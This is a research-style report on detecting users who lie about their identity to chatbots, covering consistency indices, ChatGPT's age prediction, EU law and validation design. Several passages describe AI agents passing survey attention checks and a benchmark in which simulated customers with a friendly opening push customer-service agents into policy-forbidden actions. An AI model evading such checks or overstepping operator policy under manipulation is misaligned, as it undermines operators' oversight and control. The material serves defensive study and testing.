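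The Mahalanobis distance can penalise severe illness because it measures how far a patient is from the average. Take two symptoms that correlate at 0.8. For a patient whose answers are a and b standard deviations above average,

D² = (a² + b² − 1.6ab) / 0.36

A patient who is 3 standard deviations above average on both symptoms scores 10 on this index, while one who is 0.9 above on one symptom and 0.9 below on the other scores 8.1. A cutoff of 9.2, which 1% of people would exceed if scores were normally distributed, therefore flags only the first patient, whose answers agree perfectly and describe a severe illness. On the Brief Symptom Inventory, the index wrongly flagged only patients with moderate to severe symptoms.

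The longest run had the opposite bias and mostly flagged patients with few symptoms. A patient who is nearly well may truthfully answer "not at all" to a dozen questions in a row. The long runs in the real data were mostly zeros, although a very ill patient who truthfully answers "extremely" each time would also produce a long run.

Within-person variability produced false flags mainly for patients with moderate symptoms. On a scale from 0 to 4, a patient whose average answer is m can have a standard deviation of at most √[m(4 − m)]. This maximum is 2 when the average is 2 but only about 0.9 when the average is 0.2, so patients with very mild or very severe symptoms are very unlikely to reach a high cutoff.

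The lz statistic, which compares answers with a model of how people at the same level of severity respond, was the fairest index in the simulation. The simulation may have overstated its fairness somewhat, because the simulated patients came from models similar to the one that lz uses. In the real answers to the longer questionnaire, lz was more closely related to severity than in the simulation. Severely ill patients may have been more careless, or the index may be less fair than it appeared.

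Which patients were flagged also depended heavily on the index and cutoff. With a lenient cutoff, lz and two counts of Guttman errors flagged 14 to 20% of patients, compared with under 3.5% with a stricter one. The three indices correlated highly, but even with the stricter cutoff they often flagged different patients. Of the patients flagged by at least one index on the Brief Symptom Inventory, 24% were flagged by all three and 55% by just one.

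The study probably understates the problem for an AI assistant that anybody can use, because the clinics had excluded people who knew too little Dutch, could not read or had serious cognitive impairments. The study also included few patients likely to have psychosis. The nearest evidence on such patients is from the secure psychiatric hospital where the MMPI's combined inconsistency scale flagged a far larger share of people than in the general population, though some of those flags may have been correct.

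Inconsistency may also be an early sign of dementia. *Atypical survey response patterns as early indicators of dementia onset* (Schneider, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combined eight long-term studies of 76,350 people aged 50 or over who did not have dementia at the start. The risk of later dementia was 22 to 31% higher for each standard deviation of additional inconsistency, depending on the index used to measure it. The association shrank but remained after the researchers adjusted for scores on cognitive tests. A preference for extreme answers did not predict dementia. These modest group differences can't diagnose anyone, but they show that a detector could flag people because their memory or attention has begun to fail.

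### How ChatGPT predicts a user's age

ChatGPT has a system that acts on a mismatch between what users say about themselves and how they behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced in January that the company would estimate which accounts belong to people under 18. The model uses the account's age, when and how the person uses it, and the age they gave. The current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds general conversation topics. Stated age is only one of several signals, so the system isn't a consistency index. But the prediction can override the stated age, and it can change later even if the user has been using the adult version.

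Since August 2026, accounts that the system places under 18 have received ChatGPT for Teens. This version limits graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent role-play, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, reports that the model also shouldn't call itself a friend or suggest that it has feelings. If OpenAI moves someone out of the adult version, their account stays active, and OpenAI sends them an email and a prompt to verify their age.

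An adult who wants to return to the adult version gives Persona, the verification company, a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes these within seven days and sends OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI then stops predicting that person's age.

The main published error rate is for minors. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in March 2026 that the system had at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so the system could have misclassified about 12 million of them. It may have improved since then.

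The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* raises further doubts about the system's sensitivity. In October 2026, the institute, which belongs to the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, reported that its test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even after testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. Test accounts may lack the long history that the system relies on, and a single claim to be 13 could come from a story or a child borrowing a parent's phone. Still, a simple comparison of stated ages would have detected the contradiction.

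OpenAI does not appear to have published a false-positive rate for adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults, including paying subscribers, who were put in teen mode, but such reports can't show how common the problem is. The rate matters because, if ChatGPT has about 900 million adult users a week, each percentage point of false positives would affect nine million of them.

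### What a wrong flag costs

Experiments by Zheng and colleagues suggest that an honest user may get a much less useful answer when the assistant ignores their explanation. If an assistant stopped believing the nurse, she might not learn which warning signs to look for in a sedated patient. A relative caring for that patient at home could need the information even more and have no professional source for it.

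The user may also have to choose between restricted access and submitting a photo or an identity document. TechRadar quotes a user who called the system a "great way to force people to upload selfies" and another who threatened to cancel their subscription if OpenAI asked for one. People who have no valid ID, or are afraid to show it, have fewer ways to correct a mistake. A ban would be even worse for someone who depends on the assistant for work.

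Detection requires surveilling everyone, including people it never flags. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* objects that age prediction involves collecting ever more data about how people use ChatGPT. A consistency detector would be more intrusive because it would have to store what people say about their jobs, families and health.

Users might respond by saying less about themselves, since every additional fact gives the detector another chance to find a contradiction. The assistant would then know less about why they were asking. No study seems to have tested this with chatbots, but the outpatient study raised a related concern, that direct checks could make patients feel distrusted and less motivated in treatment.

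### Why some errors may be acceptable

OpenAI has argued openly for accepting that some adults will be treated as teenagers. *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* says ChatGPT will default to the under-18 version when there is doubt about a user's age, and calls asking for ID a privacy compromise for adults but "a worthy tradeoff". An adult in teen mode can still use the assistant for most purposes and may be able to reverse the mistake in a few minutes, whereas a vulnerable teenager could come to serious harm in the adult version.

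This argument depends on the response being light and reversible. In January, OpenAI promised that wrongly classified adults would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. Its help page now says that adults moved out of the adult version can verify at any time, but that availability varies for other accounts. A temporary fault has also shown the option to some people who can't use it. The argument also depends on how well the system protects minors. If it still misses 12% of them, adults are accepting mistakes in return for incomplete protection.

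The argument is stronger for age than for contradictions in general. Being under 18 is itself the reason for the extra protection, whereas a contradiction is only weak evidence of a lie, and many lies are harmless. A somewhat more cautious answer about sedatives may be worth some errors, but withholding first-aid advice on the same evidence would be hard to justify.

### Safeguards

An operator should measure false-positive rates separately for people who differ in language, education, age and health, using volunteers whose accounts it can verify. An average can hide a serious problem in a small group. The samples don't have to be enormous, but they can't be tiny either. If a detector flags none of 300 honest people in a group, the operator can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, because

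0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If one group has a much higher rate, the operator should first look for a fairer measure, as the outpatient study did with lz. Adjusting results for education or illness, as in the Irish study, may explain a difference without helping anyone the detector wrongly flags.

The assistant should also treat corrections as a normal part of conversation. *Assessing asylum seekers, refugees and undocumented migrants* advises clinicians to check back often with patients and discuss the parts of their account that seem inconsistent. An assistant could ask the nurse, "Which qualification are you working towards?", which lets her explain the contradiction without accusing her. If her explanation is plausible, the detector should update its record and not count the old statement against her later.

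If a flag leads to a restriction, the operator should send the user a notice that quotes the conflicting statements, since people can't correct a misunderstanding they don't know about. Appeals should go to someone who can reverse the decision, and users shouldn't have to provide an ID when other evidence is enough. The operator should delete the flag and the stored statements once they are no longer needed. Persona's seven-day limit for ID documents shows that short deadlines are practical.

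An operator should record that two statements appear to conflict, not that the user lied. *Refugee blues* concludes that judges are wrong to assume that discrepancies necessarily indicate fabrication. Failing an instructed item may not mean that someone missed the instruction, since *More than just noise* cites a study in which about 61% of people who failed one said they had noticed it. Operators should have evidence beyond the contradiction before accusing anyone of deception.

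### Profiling and automated decisions under EU law

Some of these safeguards are already legal duties in the European Union. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability, behaviour or health. A detector that scores users' consistency almost certainly fits this definition. The operator therefore needs a lawful basis, must tell people about the processing, and must keep the data accurate and store it no longer than necessary. People can also object in some circumstances. OpenAI's help page gives an email address for objections to age prediction.

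Article 22 of the GDPR sets stricter rules for decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. An operator may make such decisions only if a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. An automatic ban from a service someone needs for work could well count as a significant effect, but a slightly more cautious answer from the chatbot probably would not.

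Adding a human reviewer may not be enough to avoid these rules. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An operator whose reviewers approve nearly every flag might face the same argument. The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025, so operators should check the version in force.

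The GDPR also gives health data special protection. An operator that used inconsistency scores to infer dementia or mental illness would be processing health data, and would generally need explicit consent or another specific exception. An operator that never tried to infer these conditions could still accumulate years of scores that someone else might use to do so.

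## Testing the detector against people who know about it

If an operator shows flagged users which of their statements conflict, liars learn what to avoid next time. Even without such notices, people will compare experiences online and work out roughly what triggers a flag. The conscripts in the survey experiments by Goldammer and colleagues had to avoid detection, but that doesn't mean they knew how the checks worked.

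### Coaching for clinical tests

Lawyers sometimes coach clients before a psychological assessment, so clinical researchers have studied how much coaching helps. Coaches may describe the condition to be feigned or the test's built-in checks, called validity scales. Aparcero and colleagues (2021) combined 99 studies of feigning on the MMPI-2, with 19,536 participants. According to Palo Alto University's summary, *You Can’t Pull a Fast One on the MMPI-2*, coaching about the condition made no difference, but coaching about the validity scales helped people evade them.

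The scales still worked on coached people, though less well. Even with coaching, Hedges' g, the difference between the average scores of feigners and genuine responders in standard deviations, ranged from 0.89 to 1.95. Coaching about the checks reduced g by 40%, to 1.19, for the F scale of rare answers. It reduced g by only about 10%, to 1.29, for Fp, the scale of symptoms that even psychiatric inpatients rarely report.

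These figures imply that g was about 2.0 for F and 1.4 for Fp without coaching. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, a cutoff with a 5% false-positive rate has a sensitivity of

Φ(g − 1.645)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Scale | Sensitivity without coaching | Sensitivity with coaching about the checks |
|---|---|---|
| F | 63% | 32% |
| Fp | 42% | 36% |

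F works much better than Fp until people learn about it, and then Fp works slightly better. An operator that tests two detectors only on liars who don't know about them could therefore choose the wrong one. Fp may still work on coached people because they know to avoid bizarre answers but don't know which plausible symptoms real patients rarely have.

Coaching had no apparent effect in a later experiment with the MMPI-3, in which 304 people feigned post-traumatic stress disorder or depression. About half of them first learned about the symptoms and the validity scales. Each of the four groups had 74 to 80 people, enough to detect a drop as large as the one for F, but the experiment could easily have missed a drop as small as the one for Fp.

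*The Impact of Different Forms of Coaching* (Puente-López, Pina and colleagues, 2022) separated the kinds of coaching more clearly. The study used the Structured Inventory of Malingered Symptomatology (SIMS), a set of 75 true-or-false questions, many about unlikely symptoms. Students imagined having mostly recovered from a traffic accident but pretending to be ill to get compensation. The researchers compared them with 58 real patients who had nothing to gain from exaggerating.

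| Group | Flagged at the lower cutoff (above 14) | Flagged at the higher cutoff (above 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Feigning, no coaching | 89% | 78% |
| Told about the symptoms | 98% | 89% |
| Warned not to overdo it | 82% | 59% |
| Told about the symptoms and warned | 80% | 69% |
| Told how such tests work | 78% | 58% |
| Real patients | 17% | 10% |

Students who had learned only about the symptoms were the easiest to catch, perhaps because they knew of more symptoms to claim. Knowing how the test works reduced its sensitivity by 20 percentage points at the higher cutoff, but with 45 students in each group, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 1 to 39 points.

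The students who knew how the test worked also overcorrected, averaging 7 on a depression questionnaire where the real patients averaged 21. Scores that low would have given them a weak case for compensation. A check can therefore be useful even when liars evade it, if evading it forces them to claim less.

All these scales test for exaggeration, so the results don't show how well people could learn to avoid contradictions. But the results suggest that an operator should worry more about someone posing as a nurse who knows the assistant compares her statements than about one who has read a nursing textbook. Avoiding contradictions may also be easier than guessing which symptoms are rare, because a liar only has to keep notes of what she has said.

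### An AI respondent that remembers its answers

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that completes online surveys using OpenAI's o4-mini. For each survey, the program received an invented age, sex, race, education, income and home state, and it kept a record of its earlier answers. Its general prompt of about 500 words contained instructions to answer as a person with those traits would.

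Westwood gave the program 20 attention checks 300 times each, with a new identity every time. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It never claimed to have visited the moon or been elected president, so it would also pass infrequency items that catch careless people. When Westwood set tasks that are easy for a model but hard for most people, such as reciting the Constitution, the program declined 97.7% of the time.

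The program also handled reverse-worded items coherently. Westwood measured this with Cronbach's alpha, which shows how closely the answers to a scale's items rise and fall together across respondents:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − Σ sᵢ² / s_T²)

Here k is the number of items, sᵢ² is the variance of the answers to item i, and s_T² is the variance of the total score. Alpha was 0.99 for a scale of how much people enjoy thinking, 0.70 for a short personality test, and only 0.49 for Need for Chaos, a scale of how much people want to see society torn down.

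Almost all of the invented people rejected almost every statement about chaos, averaging 1.14 on a scale from 1 to 7, and two of the statements drew no agreement at all. Alpha is often low when answers vary so little, so the low figure doesn't mean that the invented people contradicted themselves. Westwood suspects that the model's safety training made it less likely to endorse such statements. He could have fixed this by editing the prompt, but chose not to tune the program to the test.

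High alphas don't prove that each invented person was consistent, because alpha describes the whole group. The answers about family life are more relevant to a claimed identity. One invented 88-year-old grandmother reported three children but no time spent at children's sports, because hers had grown up. The program had inferred a detail that nobody gave it and made that detail fit the rest of her story.

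Weaker models can pass simple checks too. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) tested three open models small enough to run on one ordinary graphics card. All three passed the attention checks embedded in the survey's question pages in all 600 runs. The task was easier because the web page's code exposed each question's type and possible answers.

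### Surviving on a real platform

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing isolated checks is much easier than staying undetected on a survey platform. Platforms such as Prolific follow each account over time, record its devices and look for unusual patterns across many surveys. An agent would have to build up a credible history there, and Westwood didn't test whether his could. He also withheld his code, so other researchers can't reproduce the result. The critics' distinction between passing checks and staying undetected is sound, even though one of the five works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

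Later field studies give different estimates of how many AI agents are already taking surveys. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,200 respondents recruited from ten platforms. Its main check examined each respondent's software environment rather than their answers, and flagged 11 to 16% of responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on every other platform.

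Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that this check had correctly identified all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and cleared all 124 completed by people. But a check with a true false-positive rate of 2.4% would still have a 5% chance of clearing all 124 people, so every flag on the platforms where it flagged 1% or less could be false. Westwood also points out that outsiders can't test the check because Prolific owns it and hasn't released it.

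Chen, Urminsky and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found that between 6% and 41% of participants failed their tests on seven platforms, compared with 2.4% of people they tested in person. People probably pay more attention when a researcher is in the room, so some of those who failed online may have been careless humans.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Guntuku, 2026) avoided unreliable detectors by linking survey workers' donated ChatGPT histories to records of their submissions. Workers had used ChatGPT for 1% of 712,930 submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those. Workers who cheated often may have been less willing to donate their histories, and the method misses use of other chatbots. It also measures people getting help from AI, not agents working alone.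 Robinson, in *The Bots Have Arrived*, says such agents make up less than 0.1% of traffic at the survey company CloudResearch and that most are easy to catch, though a handful are "genuinely impressive".

AI agents therefore seem to be rare on most of the better survey platforms, but this is only slightly reassuring for a chatbot operator. A survey may pay a dollar or two, while someone who wants help with a crime may have far more to gain. Many chatbot accounts are new and have no history to check. A liar also doesn't need an agent that can navigate web pages undetected, since they can type the messages themselves and use a second chatbot to keep their story consistent.

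AI agents that can complete surveys are also cheap. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine agents complete a short survey 40 times each. The most expensive agent cost $1.81 per survey, and three ran on the researchers' own computer for only the cost of electricity. No single check reliably caught all nine.

### When coherence is cheap

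Honest users answer from memory and have no reason to compare each message with what they said last month, but liars have good reason to, and a language model can do it for them in seconds. If most liars do this, a strict consistency check could flag honest people more often than liars.

Suppose that a detector flags a share f of honest users, u of liars who work unaided and e of liars who use a language model. If a share q of liars use one, the detector's sensitivity is

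s = (1 − q) u + q e

When u is greater than f and f is greater than e, the detector flags honest users more often than liars if

q > (u − f) / (u − e)

The table uses invented figures for a lenient and a strict setting.

| Setting | Honest users flagged | Unaided liars flagged | Aided liars flagged | Share of aided liars above which the detector does worse than chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5% | 40% | 1% | 90% |
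| Strict | 30% | 70% | 2% | 59% |

The strict setting fails sooner than the lenient one because it flags many more honest users but hardly any more of the liars who use a language model. Once a setting fails, a flag is evidence that the user is honest. The detector loses much of its value before then, since the lenient setting's sensitivity falls from 40% to about 20% if half of the liars use a language model.

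Nobody has measured these rates for chatbot users, but the survey evidence suggests that e could be low. When Gordon's team ran real AI agents through their survey, the agents did better than humans on nearly every quality measure. But Gordon told Retraction Watch that the responses flagged in the field were "low consistency, low comprehension, low honesty", and probably came from old-fashioned scripted bots. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* concludes that researchers can no longer treat careful, coherent answers as a sign of good data.

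An operator might respond by looking for too much coherence. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, asked 37 language models to answer a 68-item workplace questionnaire as if they were particular Lithuanian employees. The models' answers varied less than people's, with an average within-person standard deviation of 0.79 compared with 1.19. A simple classifier distinguished the models from people with a median AUC of 0.99. Telling the models to avoid these biases, or showing them real people's answers, didn't close the gap.

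That result depends on everyone answering the same 68 questions, which chatbot users don't do. A liar who uses a model only to check a story for contradictions would write most of it themselves, so the story might not have the same regularities. A detector that penalised tidy accounts would flag honest people who had copied their work history from a CV.

Rilla and colleagues found that open-ended answers distinguished agents from people better than timing or ratings did. Conversations consist almost entirely of open-ended text, so this finding may also help detect agents there. But model-written text is weak evidence of a false identity, because honest users also get help with their writing, particularly in a second language.

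Difficult tasks can also expose a false persona. *Two-Faced Social Agents* (2025) found that models playing people from different backgrounds expressed suitably different preferences, but GPT-5 and Gemini's performance on SAT problems showed no statistically significant differences between roles. Such a check might catch an adult pretending to be a child who struggles with algebra. It is less useful against someone pretending to be a nurse, because a model can supply the knowledge they lack.

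Liars can easily stay coherent with the tools they have, but only if they use them. Robinson's easily caught agents and the scripted bots on Mechanical Turk suggest that many don't. Using help for only part of a task may even make people less coherent. Online participants who outsourced some of their work performed better than others but were less consistent on questionnaire scales. A consistency check may therefore still catch careless attackers after it stops catching capable ones.

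It also fails when the comparison uses facts the liar didn't write. The survey company Verasight says an AI agent on its panel would need a verified phone number, details that match public records, a stable location and consistent answers across surveys. Verasight is describing its own product, but a language model makes only the last of these requirements easy to meet. The external evidence that some AI companies already demand for risky services has the same advantage.

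Long histories help for a similar reason if the liar can't rewrite them. Someone who buys or steals an account that has spent two years asking about bookkeeping will have trouble using it to impersonate a nurse. A long history of statements alone is less useful, because a patient liar can keep a record of everything they have said, and an honest user is likely to contradict herself more often as the years pass.

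### Attacks with no contradiction to find

Some attackers don't need to keep a complicated story straight. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that handle customer service for a simulated shop and can change orders and accounts. In one part, a customer first makes an ordinary request that the agent is allowed to fulfil, then tries to persuade it to do something unrelated that the shop's policy forbids. GPT-5.6-SOL played the customers and adapted its approach to the agent's replies.

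To make each customer coherent, the researchers required two AI judges to independently accept every pair of requests. One judge checked that the two requests formed a plausible continuous story, and the other checked that the first didn't contradict or undermine the second. Human reviewers then checked 356 candidate pairs and agreed with the judges on all but one. The final set had 353 pairs.

With the friendly opening, the six agents failed 56% of the tests on average, compared with 39% when the customer made only the forbidden request. The failure rates with the opening ranged from 42% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 66% for DeepSeek-V3.2. An agent also failed if it resisted the attack but then didn't complete a permitted alternative, so not every failure was a successful attack. The extra length of the conversation doesn't seem to explain the increase. Two of the models failed 57% of the tests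 with the opening, but only 40% when the attack was similarly long and had no such opening.

Nobody ran a consistency detector on these conversations, but one that compared the customer's two requests should find no contradiction. The simulated customers did sometimes make false claims, such as that another employee had already approved the request, but these conflicted with the shop's records rather than with anything else the customer had said. One defence the researchers tested checks each proposed action against the shop's policy and database. On the attacks without a friendly opening, it reduced the average failure rate from 39% to 31%, and the agents more often managed both to refuse forbidden requests and to handle legitimate ones well.

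An operator should also not treat consistency as a reason to trust a user. If an assistant relaxes its rules for users with a long, coherent history, an attacker can get the relaxed rules by making a few honest requests first.

### Designing a validation study

An operator that still wants to use a consistency detector would have to test it on its own users. The operator should set the threshold and the unit of decision before the study begins, so that nobody can choose them to make the results look better.

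The labels for who is lying must be independent of the consistency score. If reviewers label people as liars because their statements conflict, the detector will seem accurate even if it works badly. The operator could recruit people whose professions it has verified, then ask some to chat as themselves and others to claim a different profession. The liars could try to obtain harmless, fictional information that the assistant is told to give only to nurses, so that the study doesn't teach anyone anything dangerous.

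Volunteers who know they are in a study may be unusually careful, which would make the false-positive rate look too low. Following Guntuku's use of donated chat histories, the operator could instead ask verified volunteers for permission to score conversations they had before they heard of the study. These would include the jokes, borrowed accounts and half-finished stories that artificial conversations often lack. The operator should compare honest and deceptive conversations of similar length and topic, since otherwise the detector may only be learning to recognise the task.

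Results for subgroups need confidence intervals. If a detector flags 30 of 3,000 honest users, its false-positive rate is 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 1.4%. If it flags 3 of the 100 who write in a second language, the interval for that group runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%. The operator would need to test more people from that group to tell whether the detector wrongly flags them more often than other users.

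The study should also compare the detector with one that looks only for harmful content. Suppose a content detector catches 100 of 200 liars while flagging 1% of honest users. The operator could add the consistency score and adjust the thresholds so that the combination still flags 1% of honest users. The score has helped if the combination catches 120 liars. If it catches only 95, raising the content detector's threshold to make room for the score's false flags lost more liars than the score added.

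A measure from TACT-Bench could help to judge the assistant's behaviour after a flag. Hashemi Rad and colleagues match each attack with one or more similar requests that the agent should fulfil, and calculate

PST = (1 / N) Σ rᵢ cᵢ

Here N is the number of attacks, rᵢ is 1 if the agent safely refuses attack i and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is the share of the matching legitimate requests that it completes. An agent that refuses every request scores zero. If an attacker falsely claims to be a nurse, the matching requests could be similar questions from real nurses.

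### Recruiting informed attackers

The people playing liars should include some who know exactly how the detector works. An operator could randomly assign them to four groups, as in the SIMS experiment. One would receive only a false identity, another would also learn about the profession, a third would learn how the detector works, and the fourth would learn this too and have a language model to help. Comparing the last two groups would show whether coherence is as easy to produce as the survey evidence suggests.

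An operator could also copy how Puente-López and colleagues checked that participants took part properly. Their students had to pass a quiz about their instructions, rated their own effort afterwards, and earned extra course credit only if they played the assigned role. The operator could pay a bonus to liars who obtain the information without triggering a flag. It should test with people as well as AI attackers, because the model playing the customer in TACT-Bench sometimes refused to act as an attacker, and the researchers had to discard those conversations.

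Testers should have several attempts, because real attackers can open new accounts and learn from their mistakes. If the detector catches a liar with probability s on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts gets past it is

1 − sᵏ

A detector that catches 70% of attempts would miss at least one of three attempts about 66% of the time. Learning between attempts would raise this figure, while linking the attempts to the same person would lower it.

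The operator should repeat the study a few months after deployment, with new testers and recent conversations. It can't rely on the number of flags alone, because a fall could mean that there are fewer liars or that they have become better at avoiding detection. The operator can distinguish the two only by using testers whose identities it knows. It should also repeat the test after each major update to the assistant or to the model that extracts claims, because these updates could change the error rates.

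### What result would justify using it

Whether a detector is good enough depends on what a flag will trigger. Bayes' rule gives a convenient way to set the standard, since a flag multiplies the odds that a user is lying by s / f, the detector's sensitivity divided by its false-positive rate. If a response is worthwhile only when the probability of a true case exceeds p, and the base rate is b, the detector needs

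s / f > [ p / (1 − p) ] × [ (1 − b) / b ]

The table applies this to the invented costs from the earlier ladder of responses. It compares each response with the next milder one, assuming that one user in 100 is a true case.

| Response | Probability needed | Ratio of sensitivity to false-positive rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer without relying on the claim | 3.7% | 4 |
| Send to human review | 23% | 30 |
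| Restrict what the user can do | 71% | 248 |

Suppose the detector flags 60 of 200 informed testers who had a language model, and 30 of 3,000 honest users. Its sensitivity is 30% and its false-positive rate is 1%, so the ratio of the two is 30, with a 95% confidence interval from about 20 to 45. Even the lower limit is comfortably high enough to justify answering without relying on the claim, but it doesn't clearly justify human review and is far too low to justify a restriction. Even a detector that caught every informed liar would need a false-positive rate below about 0.4% to justify a restriction.

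These ratios hold only if the base rate is right. If only one user in 1,000 is a true case, the detector needs a ratio of about 38 to justify even the more cautious answer. The operator should also calculate the ratio for conversations that its content detector has cleared, because a consistency flag would change the outcome only in those conversations.

A sensible minimum standard for use would be that the lower confidence limit for informed testers exceeds the required ratio, that no subgroup's false-positive rate makes the response unjustified for its members, and that the detector and content detection together catch more liars than content detection alone. The result should also hold up in the later test. If the detector still catches careless liars but flags informed ones no more often than honest users, the operator could log its flags for research but would have no good reason to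 restrict anyone because of them.
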